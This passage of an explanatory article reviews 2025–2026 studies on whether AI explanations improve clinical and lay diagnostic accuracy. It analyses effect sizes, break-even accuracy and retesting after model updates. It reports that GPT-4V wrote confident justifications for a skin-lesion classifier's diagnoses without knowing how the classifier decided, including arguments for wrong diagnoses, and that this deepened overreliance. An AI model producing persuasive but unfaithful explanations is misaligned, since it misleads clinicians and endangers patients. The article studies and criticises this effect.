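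The lower workload is also ambiguous, because AICare may have saved the clinicians work or they may have checked less. In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, the senior ones inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the junior ones, though only three of the 12 were junior. Nobody saw AICare's predictions without its explanations, so even a clear gain in accuracy wouldn't have shown that the explanations helped.

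### The dermatology study

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that did include predictions without explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026. The preprint's main figures match those in DHInsights' account of the published version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

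The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Another 153 participants, all primary care physicians, had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, mostly of four skin diseases, and the AI was right about 79 percent of the time.

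Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Every group saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the other three also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images from the training data, or a short written explanation. The researchers also had some people judge each photograph before seeing the AI's diagnosis and others judge it afterward.

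A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, wrote the explanations. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, and told it to explain the diagnosis as briefly as possible. It had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so its explanations could match the classifier's reasoning only by chance. When the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, GPT-4V gave reasons for melanoma, writing in one case that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

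For lay people, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help that improved decisions more when the AI was right also worsened them more when it was wrong. Explanations that helped people judge the advice would have increased the gains and reduced the losses. These explanations seem instead to have made people more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right.

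Even poor explanations had this effect. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people did about 12 points better with GPT-4V's text than with a heatmap. They may have found sentences easier to accept than a heatmap they had to interpret themselves.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for an overall benefit. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated that wrong advice reduced accuracy by 4.8 points more when it came with GPT-4V's explanations than when it came as predictions alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). They found no significant difference in overall accuracy among the four kinds of help.

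Across all four, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, but most of the gain came from the harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half the photographs showed moles, so accuracy on melanoma can have risen by only about 1 point. The AI mainly prevented false alarms, which is useful, but missing a melanoma is much more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

### What happened to the physicians

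Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. Bare predictions raised this by 25.8 points and GPT-4V's explanations by 17.7, the smallest of the four gains. Explanations therefore did 8.1 points worse than bare predictions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "performed best" with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but it doesn't establish that explanations reduced accuracy.

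Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which may well have helped, but the physicians' accuracy was also very low to begin with, so it could not fall much. A physician who would have given the wrong diagnosis anyway can follow bad advice without scoring any lower.

They also made limited use of good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, but it would have been right about 79 percent of the time if they had copied the AI. The right answer was among their three diagnoses about 60 percent of the time, so many probably listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. A group that doesn't fully accept correct advice will also look resistant to wrong advice.

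To check whether expertise mattered, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task and found more "deferential" people among them than among the physicians. Participants counted as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. This includes both people who followed the AI and people who didn't know the answer, so the comparison is only modest evidence that experience protects against overreliance. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate without AI.

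The explanations did have one encouraging effect, which was to make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with GPT-4V's text, compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which may matter more in primary care than getting the diagnosis right first time. When the AI was wrong, though, the text made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

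### The break-even point

GPT-4V's explanations helped lay people more than bare predictions did when the AI was right, and hurt them more when it was wrong. Which is better on average depends on how often the AI is right. The extra gain was 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points, and the extra loss was 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points. If the AI is right with probability p, the explanations win when

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p)

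This gives p > 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58 percent. In the study p was 83 percent, so the explanations produced a net gain of 2.9 points.

By the same calculation, lay people do better with bare predictions than with no AI only when p is above 63 percent, and with explained predictions only when p is above 61 percent. An AI that is right 58 percent of the time is therefore not accurate enough to show them, with or without explanations. If average accuracy were all that mattered, the written explanation would be the better choice for any AI accurate enough to use.

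Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose a clinic gives w times as much weight to a right answer that the AI spoils as to a wrong answer that it corrects. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, explanations are better than bare predictions when 4.8p > 6.5w(1 − p). At the study's 83 percent, bare predictions become the better choice once w exceeds about 3.7. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, w would have to exceed 14. A clinic worried about missed cancers could easily choose a weight above 3.7.

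The break-even point of 58 percent is also a rough estimate. With the extra gain held at 4.8 points, it ranges from 6 to 66 percent across the confidence interval for the extra loss. The calculation also assumes the effects stay constant as the AI's accuracy changes, which is unlikely. People who see an AI fail repeatedly will probably stop following it, with or without an explanation.

### Who should judge first

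The dermatology study recommends that people make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI describes physicians' main vulnerability as their tendency to defer to the AI when they see its diagnosis first.

The data support this only weakly. By the end of each case, people who had judged first were no more accurate than people who had seen the AI first. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the share classed as deferential by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this wasn't statistically significant. The biggest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who read GPT-4V's explanations, which amounts to about four people because the 153 physicians were split into eight groups.

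Judging first may have a drawback too. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 points, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. People may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to, but the study didn't include the opposite order for comparison.

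Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's advice still makes sense where overreliance is the greater danger, such as among junior staff. It also gives the hospital a continuing record of how the advice changes judgments. But a hospital that plans to show the advice first should test the explanation that way, because results from one workflow may not apply to the other.

### Other results from 2025 and 2026

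Explanations slightly improved dermatologists' accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7 percent when the advice included explanations, a significant difference (p = 0.013). Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study of the same kind of system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised trust and confidence, but Xu and colleagues cite it as finding no significant difference in accuracy.

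*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 brain scans. They worked without AI, with the AI's predictions alone, and with predictions marked on the scan. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. When it was correct, marked predictions multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise an accuracy of 70 percent to about 81 percent.

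The effect is substantial, but it combines the influence of the advice and the explanation, and it leaves out cases where the AI was wrong. Despite the title of Yesil's article, it doesn't show that the markings improved accuracy beyond what correct advice alone would have achieved. The trial's other main finding was that underreliance lowered accuracy more than overreliance did. This is partly because correct advice is more common than incorrect advice. If the AI is right in 80 percent of cases, readers have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice.

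The biggest gains came on a task outside medicine. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 students ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted mistake. Some students read the solutions as plain text, while others used interactive displays that showed the reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a diagram linking each quantity to the next. Students with the diagram located 85.2 percent of the mistakes, those with the other two displays about 80 percent, and those with plain text 66.1 percent.

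Students with the diagram were also better at judging whether a solution was right, with an accuracy of 85.6 percent compared with 73.5 percent. This is weaker evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about whether the displays made students reject good reasoning.

### Why the results differ

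Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are set side by side:

| Study | What it compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | GPT-4V's explanation with bare advice | +2.9 points overall, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | GPT-4V's explanation with bare advice | −8.1 points, not significant |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Explained advice with bare advice | +2.8 points, significant |
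| Zhu and colleagues | Explained advice with no AI | +10 points, not significant |
| Brain-scan trial, as told by Yesil | Correct explained advice with no AI | Odds multiplied by 1.84, significant |
| Zhou and colleagues | Diagram of the reasoning with plain text | +19.1 points in locating mistakes, significant |

Only the first three rows separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, and the effects there are small or uncertain. The larger effects come from comparisons against having no AI, or from a different kind of task.

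The mathematics students could check the explanation itself because the problem contained everything they needed and each step was either right or wrong. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border lacks the expertise to judge how irregular a border must be to matter. A dermatologist can check that claim against the image, but neither the dermatologist nor the lay person can check whether the classifier used the border.

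*A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that supports this account. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were simpler to check than the task was to do, but not when they were as complicated as the task. This suggests judging each line of the readmission display by how easily a doctor can check it. The line "no points for the kidneys" has a good chance of exposing an error because a doctor can compare it with a blood test in seconds.

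The task people are given also matters. Zhou and colleagues told their students to look for mistakes, and nearly every solution had one. Doctors on a ward mostly want to reach a decision, and most of the advice they see is right. An explanation that helps people find errors when they are looking for them may help much less when they aren't.

Finally, the explanations in these studies varied widely in quality. GPT-4V generated arguments for whatever diagnosis it was given, so its text didn't show when the classifier had used the wrong evidence. The dermatology study is therefore strong evidence against adding persuasive text to an AI's answer, but much weaker evidence about faithful explanations, which might reveal that the classifier had relied on a ruler or a hair in the image.

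### When to stop revising

Experts will always find something to improve in an explanation. A team can stop revising it when it passes its faithfulness tests on the current model, the gain in accuracy holds up with new experts and new cases, and wrong advice does no more harm with the explanation than without it.

The team has to decide beforehand how much extra harm it will accept. Suppose the limit is 5 points. In the reader study, the loss from wrong advice is 3 points larger with the explanation than without it, with a confidence interval from 2 points smaller to 8 points larger. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the explanation hasn't passed, because an extra loss of 8 points is still plausible. The hospital needs more judgments before it can rule out a loss that large.

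Repeated testing also produces false successes. If a team makes ten revisions that have no effect and tests each one at the usual 5 percent level, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. This is another reason to save new cases for a single final test, and to replace them if the explanations fail that test and the team revises them again.

If doctors still decide no better with the explanation than with the advice alone after several revisions, the hospital may be right to stop revising. It can then show doctors only the advice and keep the full explanation for auditors, who use it for a different purpose. The hospital could also keep an explanation that saves time without improving accuracy, if it passes the test with wrong advice.

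### What to retest after an update

A reader study covers one combination of model, explanation and users. The amount of retesting depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording, order or layout | A reader study with right and wrong advice |
| The threshold for acting on a score | The omission test, and a review of patients whose decision changes |
| The explanation software, or the language model that writes the text | The faithfulness tests, a check of the text against the calculated numbers, and a small reader study |
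| The model itself | All the faithfulness tests, accuracy at each hospital, the cases that experts corrected earlier, and the reader study if the model now makes different mistakes |
| The patients, equipment or staff | Accuracy and faithfulness on recent cases, and a reader study if the new users have different experience |

The cases that experts have corrected make a good permanent test set. For the readmission model, the hospital can keep pairs of records that differ only in the type of scanner and run them through every new version. If the scores in a pair differ, the model is using scanner type again. The hospital also has to check again for stand-ins for scanner type, such as the bedside entry.

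An update that makes the model more accurate can still make some decisions worse. Doctors who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully, and the remaining mistakes may be unfamiliar to them. The hospital should therefore collect new examples of wrong advice from the updated model and test whether doctors can still catch them.
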